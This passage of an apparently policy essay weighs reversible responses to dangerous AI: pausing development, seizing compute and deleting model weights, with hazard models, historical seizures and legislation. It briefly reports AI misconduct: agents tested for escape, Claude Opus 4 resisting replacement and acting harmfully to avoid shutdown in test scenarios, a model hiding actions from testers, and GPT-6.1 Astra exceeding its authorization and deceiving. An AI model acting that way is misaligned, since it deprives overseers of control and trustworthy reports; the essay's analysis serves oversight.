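Here h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and speed is the capability gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard.

Gan sets the deadline at 12 months and the ceiling on the hazard at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling in month 13 and reaches 1.2 a month by the end, a rate that would give a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within a month.

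Without any safety knowledge, the last model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling. Researchers therefore have to halve it almost six times. With all the lab's compute on safety, they would gain 0.236 units of knowledge a month, so the shortest time needed is:

ln(57) / 0.236 ≈ 17 months

The lab has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months is too short, and no policy would let the lab keep both promises.

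In Gan's solution, the lab puts all its compute into safety research for a year and does not advance capability. By the end of that year its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow the original 18-month path, with every advance exactly a year late, using 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50. The remaining 87.5 percent can go to safety research, customers or both.

In the table, productivity is relative to Gan's assumed value. The probabilities of catastrophe are for that value unless the table gives another.

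| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Learn for 12 months, then all spare compute to safety | 69% | 100% | 13% | 8% at 69% productivity, 2% at 100% |
| Learn for 12 months, then the usual 5% to safety | 108% | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |
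| Learn for 7.5 months, then 40% to safety | 100% | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |

Under the policy in the second row, customers receive nothing for 30 months. The five-year loss is still only 13 percent because, in the model, AI services grow so fast that those delivered over five years are worth almost 14 times those delivered over two. The small five-year loss would not help a company that could not survive 30 months without revenue.

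The ceiling alone limits risk less than it seems to. A lab whose hazard stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk in the table is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured any of the risks in this calculation. As in Gan's study of racing labs, most of the key numbers come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them as an example and stressed that it was highly uncertain about them. They include the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and the 40 percent chance under good regulation.

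Gan estimates how productive safety research is by assuming that a 12-month pause causes the fall from 75 to 40 percent and working backward. On that assumption, a month of research at the usual 5 percent share must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Because the model assumes the benefit of a pause, it cannot be evidence that pausing works. If the assumed benefit is right, the model shows how long a pause must last and what pausing gives up.

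Other forecasts of catastrophe are lower. Gan cites a 25 percent forecast of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed is lower and the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion, the required productivity does not change. But customers would lose the same services for a much smaller reduction in risk.

A lab can also do more safety research without pausing. In Gan's companion paper on compute, the lab takes the extra compute from customers, mostly early in the takeoff period, without delaying any advances. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during that period, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. A pause has to be compared with this alternative as well as with continuing at full speed.

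### Pause early or late?

In Gan's scenario, an early pause is worth more than a late one. If development afterward repeats the same path, the hazard that one month of pausing removes is:

m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is all the hazard still to come, and w is the state hazard of waiting. At the start of the takeoff period, with the usual share of compute for safety, the value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls as development continues and turns negative just before month 16. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer.

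Pausing later can be better than pausing at the start if stronger models make safety research more productive and old knowledge becomes obsolete. Suppose research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies. The best time to begin a year's pause is then just after month 9. Pausing then reduces the probability of catastrophe to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start, so the gain from waiting is small even under these assumptions.

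Bostrom argues for a late pause using a different measure of success, the life expectancy of people alive today. He supposes that they will live another 40 years on average without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and another 1,400 if it arrives safely and cures aging. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97 percent.

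If people can wait, safety research lowers the risk but some of them die in the meantime. Without discounting, the best wait is:

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

The initial risk is p, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. Yearly mortality is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the logarithm is not positive, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these waiting times:

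| Initial risk | Research cuts risk by 5% a year | By 20% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |

Waiting may not reduce the risk enough to be worthwhile if research is slow, and a short wait is enough if research is fast. In the middle column, people who wait should launch once the risk has fallen to about 10 percent. Few governments would accept a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and that risk is acceptable under the formula only because the possible gain in lifespan is so large.

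Bostrom then divides development into the time before a system is ready and the time between readiness and full deployment. He expects a "safety windfall" early in the second period, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. They would make very rapid progress on safety for weeks or months, fairly rapid progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause comes in this second period and lasts from a few months to a few years. In some of these, it is also worth speeding up the first period to reach the windfall sooner.

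Bostrom also considers tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. These tests can expose a very risky system but barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They still improve the outcome, because developers can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. This improvement is quasi-option value (QOV), which he notes exists only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

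The framework leaves out everyone not yet born. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he set aside how to minimize existential risk, and that other factors are also important. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In a discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote it in favor of acceleration despite its disclaimers. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's moral standpoint all things considered.

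A government that gives weight to future generations would wait longer than these figures suggest, but it could still prefer to pause late. Whether to pause late depends on whether research on current models will protect people from future ones. Gan's main scenario assumes that it will, but Bostrom doubts it.

### Four ways to slow development

The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The group recommends starting with the simplest of four options and working toward the more demanding ones, using the second or the third but not both.

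| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves outside customers | Companies can stockpile training data and improve efficiency |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Publishing may make the safety research less useful |
| Limit on models used for AI research | Only models at least nine months old | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
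| Limit on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors must estimate the risk and resist pressure |

The group considers the pause a stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation. In the long run, it prefers the limit on risk because the limit would slow companies only when slowing reduces danger. It admits that 1 percent a month is an enormous risk. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

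Gan tested versions of these rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, and each rule caused at most a year's delay. Minimum shares of compute reduced the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause that moved research compute to safety reduced it by 21 to 68. The limit on risk reduced it by as much as 74 points under some assumptions but increased it by as much as 24 under others. The limit therefore looks best in principle but was less reliable than a simple pause with safety research.

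The forecasters agree that aggressive pacing should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median dates for this range from 2027 to 2030. Some clearly favor starting now, while others see little or no benefit in it. All support an immediate trial at a moderate level, since a government that has never run such a scheme may run it badly in an emergency.

### What a pause costs

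Gan measures the harm of a pause by the services lost, and Bostrom measures it by the lives lost. About 170,000 people die every day, but the harm of delay includes only the deaths that advanced AI would have prevented, and nobody knows how many that would be.

One investor has estimated how a pause would affect share prices. The model assumes that an international agency sharply limits AI development for two years from 2028, and that markets would otherwise expect economic growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2040. In the median case, the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls 28 percent immediately and is still down 18 percent a year later. The immediate fall is almost the same whether the pause lasts one year or four.

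The estimate comes from a single model, and its author concedes that the exact figures rest on fairly arbitrary assumptions. A fall in share prices also differs from a loss to society, because it reflects profits that investors no longer expect, including profits from a technology that might have caused a catastrophe. The estimate is more useful as a political warning, since losses on that scale would create strong pressure to end a pause early.

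### If nobody learns anything

The main objection to a pause is that it does only harm if nobody learns anything from it. Suppose the next training run will bring a gain of 50 if it is safe and a loss of 200 if it is not, with a 10 percent chance that it is unsafe. Going ahead now has an expected value of 45 − 20 = 25. If a pause brings a loss of 10 and produces no information, the expected value falls to 15. If tests during the pause were certain to detect an unsafe run, the expected value of pausing would be 45 − 10 = 35. If they had a 50 percent chance of detecting one, it would be 25, the same as going ahead.

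Gan's model has one exception. A year's pause at the start of the takeoff period lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab later spends less time at the most dangerous levels of capability. This is a weak basis for a policy, because such a pause raises the risk after about month 13, and because the benefit disappears if rushing makes each step much more dangerous, as people who worry about a build-up of unused compute fear.

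To answer the objection, officials have to say at the outset what they want to learn from the pause and which results would let training resume. OpenAI came close to this in its September pause, when it tested whether agents could escape, repaired the flaws the tests revealed and then restarted. But those tests concerned containment and could not show whether a more capable model would pursue aims its developers never intended.

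The pause also needs compute for research. In Gan's model, a lab that gives all its compute to customers learns at half its usual speed, while one that moves its research compute to safety learns at more than twice that speed. The AI Futures Project's simplest option is easy to enforce, but Gan's model implies that labs would learn slowly under it. Adding safety research makes enforcement harder, because auditors struggle to distinguish it from work that makes models more capable. The group proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code, so that a company that used the pause to improve its models would also help its competitors.

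Evaluators from outside the company need access to the paused model and the power to report what they find. Until they report, officials should limit how people use the existing models, because state hazard continues during the pause. A fixed review date would force officials to compare what they have learned with what another month would add. If research has stalled and the remaining tests could not change the decision, extending the pause has no quasi-option value.

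## Taking control of compute

A pause protects people only if the developer obeys it. If a company ignores the order, or if a model has escaped its operators' control, officials may try to take charge of the chips and data centers instead. Some ways of doing this are much easier to undo than others.

### Orders, operation and ownership

The mildest form of control is an order about how a company may use its chips. Officials could, for example, forbid large training runs or limit which models the company runs. The company keeps control of its buildings, staff and passwords.

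Under temporary operation, the state runs the data centers itself or appoints managers to do so, but the company still owns them. In a transfer of ownership, the state acquires the data centers or the company's shares. The table shows how the four questions about reversal apply to each form.

| | Order on use | Temporary operation | Transfer of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does return cost? | Little | Compensation, inspections and rehiring | A sale, possibly at a loss |
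| How long does it take? | Days | Weeks or months | Years |
| What stays lost? | Progress and customers | Also staff, and certainty that nobody has copied the weights | Also the old owners' stake, unless they buy it back |
| Who can bring it about? | The officials who gave the order | Officials, a court or the legislature | The legislature and a willing buyer |

The times are rough judgments. Officials who run a data center may be able to copy the models stored there, which would be as hard to undo as publishing a secret.

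### The case for taking control

The best argument for taking control of compute is that it can enforce a halt when a company would ignore an order. Suppose a training run has a 40 percent chance of causing a loss of 200, for an expected loss of 80. If there is a 10 percent chance that the company would ignore an order to stop, a takeover that is certain to work prevents 8 more in expected loss than an order would. If that chance is 50 percent, it prevents 40 more. The takeover is justified if this difference exceeds the extra loss from reversing it.

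A takeover is therefore hard to justify against a company that usually complies with orders. Officials can find out whether it will comply by giving an order first, as long as a few days of defiance would not be disastrous.

Fines may not be enough to make a company comply. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, a company that defied an emergency shutdown order would face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day. If it thought it was about to gain much more than the fines would cost, it might choose to pay them.

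*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off electricity to data centers fast enough. If companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Even then, the machines might keep running. In two recent cases, backup power kept data centers working when they lost their grid connection.

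Officials inside a data center could shut down its servers whatever their source of power. But they would first have to find the right data center, and a takeover would not stop copies of the model running elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues think a power shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify, and the same is probably true of a takeover.

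A takeover also leaves the chips and the weights intact. If evaluators later find the model harmless, the company can run it again, and if they find it dangerous, officials can still delete it.

### How past takeovers ended

President Woodrow Wilson ordered federal control of the American railroads on December 26, 1917, eight months after the country entered the First World War. The network belonged to 441 companies, and war supplies had piled up at the Atlantic ports. Wilson set no clear end date, but in March 1918 Congress required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty, in at least as good a condition as before. In the meantime, the government would pay the owners their average operating income from the previous three years.

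The fighting ended in November 1918, but the United States never joined the Treaty of Versailles, so Congress had to pass a new law to return the railroads. Labor unions wanted the government to keep them, which Wilson and most of the public opposed. The owners regained control on March 1, 1920, after 26 months of federal control. The new law gave federal regulators more power over mergers, rates and the closure of lines, so the owners did not return to their earlier position.

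The steel takeover of 1952 ended much faster. On April 8, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents stayed on and ran the mills for the government. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no authority to seize the mills, and he returned them the same day. The workers then began the strike that the seizure was meant to prevent, and it lasted more than seven weeks.

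Britain has nationalized its steel industry twice. A Labour government took over the main companies in 1951, and in 1953 the Conservatives passed a law to sell them. Labour promised to take them back, which made investors wary. One large company was still in public ownership when Labour nationalized the industry again in 1967. The state then kept it until 1988, when Margaret Thatcher's government sold British Steel on the stock market.

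Part of that business later collapsed, and the Chinese company Jingye bought it in 2020. By April 2025 Jingye was planning to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, and raw materials were running low. A furnace that cools down is very difficult and expensive to restart. On Saturday, April 12, Parliament passed an emergency law in a single day. Jingye remained the owner, but the law allows ministers to direct a steel company to keep its equipment running, and to take over the equipment if the company refuses.

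The British government used its control to keep an option open. It could still let the furnaces close later, but if they had closed, it might never have been able to restart them. However, Parliament set no expiry date for the powers.

Truman could return the mills in a day because he had changed very little. The owners still had legal title, their own managers were in charge, and a court could end the seizure without a new law. Returning the railroads took longer because the deadline depended on a treaty, and because the government had pooled the companies' equipment and reorganized their services. Returning Britain's nationalized steel industry to private owners depended on elections and on finding buyers.

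These cases suggest that a government taking over compute should leave ownership and management in place where it can, set a calendar date for returning control, and let a court enforce that date. There are too few cases to establish a general rule.

### Why AI compute is harder to give back

A railroad that the government maintains well can be worth about as much after two years as before, but computer chips lose value however well they are maintained, because newer chips do the same work for less money. If chips lose 30 percent of their value each year, they will lose about 5 percent in eight weeks, as long as Truman held the steel mills, and 54 percent in 26 months, as long as Wilson's government held the railroads.

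The chips would also have aged if the company had kept them, but the company could have used them while they were most valuable. A promise to return them in good condition does not compensate it for that lost use.

The railroads' compensation terms would not make up for it either. Suppose a company's operating income was 1, 3 and 9 in the past three years and would have been 27 in the next. The terms would pay the company the average of the past three years, 4.3, which is about a sixth of the income it lost.

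If a government took over a company's compute, the company might still owe money for chips and data centers it had already ordered. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. Unless the government also took over these payments, the company could go bankrupt before getting any of its compute back.

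Staff may also leave, since engineers who can run a large AI data center are in demand elsewhere and some may not want to work for the government. Losing them would make the data center harder to operate during the takeover and the company harder to rebuild afterward. A government can reduce these losses by keeping the takeover short, paying the staff, and covering the company's bills.

### Could a government refuse to give compute back?

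Owning steel mills did not help Truman to resist the Supreme Court. Controlling a large share of a country's compute might help a future government to do so. The argument has four premises:

1. Whoever operates most of the compute can run advanced AI models on a scale that nobody else in the country can match.
2. Those models can help a government stay in power, for example by monitoring opponents, producing propaganda and breaking into computer systems.
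3. Judges, legislators, voters and the former owners have no comparable means of forcing the government to return the compute.
4. AI improves while the government holds the compute, so its advantage grows.

If these premises are true, a takeover makes its own reversal less likely, and increasingly so over time. Suppose a takeover has an expected benefit of 30, but a government that never gave up the compute would do harm worth 1,000. The takeover is then worthwhile only if the chance that the government keeps the compute permanently is below 3 percent. If that chance starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point each month, the government has to return the compute within six months.

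The strongest reply is that governments already have the means to defy a court. Truman commanded the armed forces, but he still obeyed the Court. A president who defies a court needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and controlling more steel would not have guaranteed Truman their cooperation. Defenders of a takeover can add that someone will control the compute anyway, and that a company's directors answer to fewer people than an elected government does.

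This reply is convincing as long as a government needs many people to cooperate, because soldiers and officials can refuse to carry out an illegal order. If AI could do enough of their work, a government would depend less on their cooperation, and the example of 1952 would be less reassuring. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many of these people AI could replace, and that number may change as models improve.

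The danger also depends on what officials can do with the compute. If they can switch chips off but cannot run anything on them, the first premise is false. A government could give inspectors the power to shut down servers, leave the passwords for running models with the company's staff, and require a court's permission for any other use. Officials could not then do safety research on the chips themselves, but the company's researchers could, under supervision.

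### Powers and proposals in late 2026

In the United States, officials would probably look first to the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law from the Korean War. The original act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Truman had not relied on that power when he seized the steel mills.

The president can still require companies to accept and prioritize government contracts, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are largely untested. A president might claim that it covers data centers, but using it to halt work would be unusual, because the Act mainly helps the government obtain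 what it needs.

The government has already threatened to use the DPA against an AI company, though to gain access to its models rather than to shut them down. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Within days, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently abandoned the threat. It instead designated the company a supply chain risk and banned its products across the government. Lawmakers who create a power to control compute for safety should expect officials to consider other uses for it.

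Most of the DPA's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to December 11, when the stopgap funding law signed in September also runs out, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. President Trump invoked the act on October 22 to provide financial incentives for oil production, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

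Several proposals would give officials clearer powers over AI, mostly powers to issue orders. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident. The bill was still in committee in late November. It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, because the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

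The FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, would let the government halt the deployment of higher-risk models (Kyler 2026, *Legislation to control AI is promising*). Anthropic has proposed leaving such decisions to federal judges in Washington, D.C., who could act only at the Commerce Department's request. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the model would have to pose an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. Requiring a judge's approval makes the power to halt models harder to misuse, but it could also delay a shutdown.

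Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further by letting officials order companies to disconnect or disable dangerous systems, and companies could forfeit assets connected with violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

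Another of his bills would transfer ownership directly, by imposing a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and putting the shares in a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). This would be much harder to reverse than a shutdown order, because a later government would have to sell the shares or give them back.

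A government can physically take over only compute it can reach. In November, Trump said he would ban American companies from building AI data centers abroad, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Trump megtiltja az amerikai cégeknek, hogy külföldön építsenek adatközpontokat* (2026). He gave few details, and it was unclear how he would enforce the ban. His stated reason was competition with China, but the ban would also keep more compute within reach of American officials.

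Under Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can already make emergency regulations to requisition property. These regulations lapse after 30 days, but ministers can make new ones.

Colgan and colleagues criticize current American proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system instead of how to do it. The terms on which the government would return compute need as much attention. A bill to renew the Defense Production Act (DPA) until 2031 would limit its priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A February draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also stop the president from controlling the general distribution of any material in the civilian market for more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days. That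 limit might not cover an order to a single company. Even if it did, chips that lose 30 percent of their value a year would lose about 41 percent before the government had to return them.

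## Deleting model weights

A developer can delete a file of weights in minutes, but the model is gone only if no other copies exist. Even then, someone may be able to recreate it from other material the developer has kept.

### What deletion destroys

A developer that deletes only the weights still has the training data, code and compute, and can train a similar model. The new model won't be identical, because training starts from random numbers and small differences along the way lead to different weights. It would probably have much the same abilities, but it might lack the behavior that alarmed officials, or have new faults.

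Deletion therefore permanently destroys the exact model, along with the best evidence about why it behaved as it did. Suppose a model hid its actions from testers. The transcripts show what it did, but researchers need the weights to run it in a new situation or to check whether a new detection method would have caught it. Their findings may also apply to other models the developer trained the same way. The government in the opening example waited only to decide what to do with one model. If testing that model would also make its successors safer, waiting is worth more than in that example.

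A model in wide use exists in many copies. Some run on the servers that handle customer requests, and others are stored as backups or checkpoints or held by cloud companies. If someone has also stolen a copy, deleting the rest takes the model away from the people who would guard and study it and leaves it with someone likely to misuse it. The developer also can no longer use its own copy to test defenses against the stolen one.

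### The retraining cost

The reversal cost of deletion is the money and time needed to train an equivalent model, plus the value lost in the meantime. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million. The training run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and the equivalent of 246 million hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A data center with 100,000 of these chips would take about 100 days to repeat the run if it ran without interruption.

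Newer models may cost more. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the cost of training the most advanced models was growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. On that trend, a run one year after Grok 4 would cost about $1.2 billion. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run in Epoch's database, as of July 2026, in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. All these estimates are uncertain, and a reasonable range is half a billion to a little over a billion dollars.

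That range covers only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final runs. Before a final run, developers pay for experiments, generate training data and train models that they never release. A developer that deletes its weights but keeps its code, data and records does not have to repeat this work. If officials destroy those too, the reversal cost could be several times higher.

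An order to destroy one company's records could make the model very expensive for that company to rebuild without doing much to stop a rival from building something similar. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost.

The developer also needs permission to retrain. It can't retrain during a pause on training or while the government controls its chips. If a government combines deletion with either measure, the deletion is irreversible until that measure ends.

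### When keeping the weights is worse

Keeping the weights also risks an irreversible outcome, because nobody can recall them once someone steals them or the developer publishes them. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own computers, train it to ignore its safeguards and pass it on.

This state hazard lasts as long as the weights exist. If the chance of theft is 1 percent a year, the cumulative chance is about 10 percent over ten years and 26 percent over thirty. Even a well-funded developer may not know how secure its systems are. In September 2026, OpenAI agents found previously unknown flaws in the company's research systems.

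Deletion is right when the risk it removes exceeds the expected value of later use and study:

(1 − q) × p × L > V

Here p is the chance that someone steals the weights while the developer stores them, and L is the harm that would follow. The chance that someone else already has a copy is q, and deletion does not help in that case. V is the value of keeping the weights:

V = min{g × B, R} + E

Let g be the chance that the model proves harmless, B the value of using a harmless model, R the cost of retraining, and E the value of studying the exact model. After deletion, the developer would retrain only if g × B exceeded R, so it never loses more than R in future use.

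In the valley, the planner pays for restoration only if the researchers' findings support it. But after a deletion, evaluators have no model to test, so the developer has to pay the full cost of retraining before it can find out whether the model is harmless.

Suppose the model has a 40 percent chance of being harmless and would then be worth $2 billion. Retraining costs $500 million, and studying the exact model is worth $100 million. The expected value in use is $800 million, which is more than the cost of retraining, so the developer would retrain after a deletion, and V is 500 + 100 = $600 million. If a theft would do $50 billion of harm and has a 2 percent chance of happening, storage carries an expected loss of $1 billion, and the government should delete the weights. If the chance of theft is 1 percent, the expected loss is $500 million, and it should keep them. It should also keep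 them if the chance is 2 percent but there are even odds that someone already has a copy, because deletion would then prevent an expected loss of only $500 million.

The calculation assumes that the developer could guard the retrained model perfectly. If it couldn't, retraining would bring back the risk of theft, and deletion would achieve less. The calculation also assumes that nobody else will soon train an equally dangerous model. If retraining is cheap, an owner who regrets deletion can reverse it more easily, but if rivals can also train such a model cheaply, deletion protects the public less.

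The government can reconsider each year whether to keep the weights, comparing the risk of storing them for another year with what researchers expect to learn in that time. The case for deletion may grow stronger or weaker. Newer models make an old one less useful, but they may also make it less dangerous, because defenders will have had time to prepare for what it can do.

### Orders to delete models

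The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, already orders companies to delete models. *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*, a final FTC order from November 2019, required the political consulting firm to delete personal data it had collected through a Facebook app, along with any "algorithms or equations" that came even partly from that data. The firm had ten days after the order took effect to delete this material and name everyone it had shared it with, and another 20 days to confirm the deletion under oath.

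The order has an exception that a safety law could copy. The firm did not have to delete material for as long as a government agency asked it, or a court order required it, to keep that material. Investigators could therefore preserve evidence before the firm destroyed it.

The FTC used the same remedy against Everalbum, which made a photo storage app. According to the FTC, the company had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology, and had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete former users' photos and any models developed with customers' photos. The law firm Weil notes that the order also imposed reporting duties for 20 years. Another law firm, Locke Lord (2024), describes similar orders against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the location data company X-Mode and the software company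 Avast.

These orders show that an agency can require a company to delete a model and swear that it has done so. They are weak evidence on whether deletion is wise in an AI emergency. The FTC acted because the companies had obtained data improperly, and it wanted to stop them from profiting. The company's loss served that purpose. In a safety case, the public may also lose evidence and a useful model. None of these orders concerned a model that cost anything like $500 million to train.

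Deletion also can't undo what a model has already done. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai received data from the dating site OkCupid in 2014 to train facial recognition models. Clarifai told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models in April 2026, after the FTC settled with OkCupid. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long they had been in use.

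### Promises to keep them

Some developers have reasons to keep models they no longer offer. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released, and of models it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It described this as a way to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process.

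Anthropic gave several reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers can still learn from old models by comparing them with new ones. Retirement also raises a safety concern, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and, when it had no other option, took harmful actions to avoid being shut down. Anthropic hopes that models will behave better if retiring them does not mean deleting them.

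The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. If so, deletion could permanently harm the model. *Model weight preservation* considers the promise a good precedent but doubts that it directly helps models as much as it may seem to. A stored file isn't running, so it is unclear how storage alone would benefit the model. But storage preserves the option to run the model again, or treat it differently, if people later find good evidence that its welfare matters.

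Anthropic calls its promise to preserve model weights "small and low-cost". Keeping a model available to the public is expensive, but storing its weights is not, so the case for deleting a model has to rest on its danger. The promise may not cover a model that the company judges too dangerous to release or use internally, the kind a government would be most likely to want deleted. It also lasts only as long as the company. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors would hold the weights as a valuable asset.

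OpenAI took a step short of deletion in September 2026 when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model gave up less often on hard tasks but did not reliably stay within its authorization or tell users clearly what it had done. Internal tests also found more deceptive behavior than in the earlier model. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, likewise attributes the decision to the model's failure to meet safety standards.

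Both reports describe a cancelled release without mentioning deletion. A developer that withholds a model can study these faults and try to correct them with further training, but it needs the weights to do so. Withholding the model protects the public from its use, but doesn't prevent theft or limit what the model might do inside the company.

### The last smallpox virus

The closest precedent for deciding whether to keep or delete a dangerous model is the long dispute over whether to destroy the remaining smallpox virus. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The last known stocks are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.

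WHO originally planned to destroy the remaining smallpox virus stocks in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. In 1996 the World Health Assembly set a new date, and it has since postponed destruction repeatedly, as Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?* recounts. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) records a 1999 decision to keep the virus for research until 2002 at the latest. Member states extended this "temporary" arrangement in the Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) because the research would not be finished in time.

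In 2011 the United States and Russia asked to keep the smallpox virus for another five years. The Moscow Times' *Russia Can Keep Smallpox* (2011) reports that Iran led the opposition, arguing that the virus might fall into the wrong hands and that scientists could already develop vaccines and drugs without it. The World Health Assembly settled on three years. KFF, a health policy organization, calls the two camps "destructionists", who thought the world would be safer without the virus, and "retentionists", who wanted more research on vaccines, treatments and tests. In 2024 the Assembly again endorsed keeping the virus, with another review planned for 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

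Supporters of keeping the smallpox virus can point to results. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that American regulators approved the first drug for treating smallpox in 2018, and that an improved vaccine had done well in a trial. But the reasons for keeping the virus had narrowed. Most members of WHO's advisory committee thought vaccine development no longer required live virus, beyond studies already under way. They disagreed about whether diagnostic tests still required it. Most still wanted live virus for work on drugs, and the committee thought it important to have a second drug that worked differently from the first.

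A second drug is a sensible aim, but there will always be another. The Assembly could extend storage repeatedly but could never reverse destruction, so each delay looked harmless by comparison. Together, the delays have kept the virus in storage for decades, although no single one committed the world to that.

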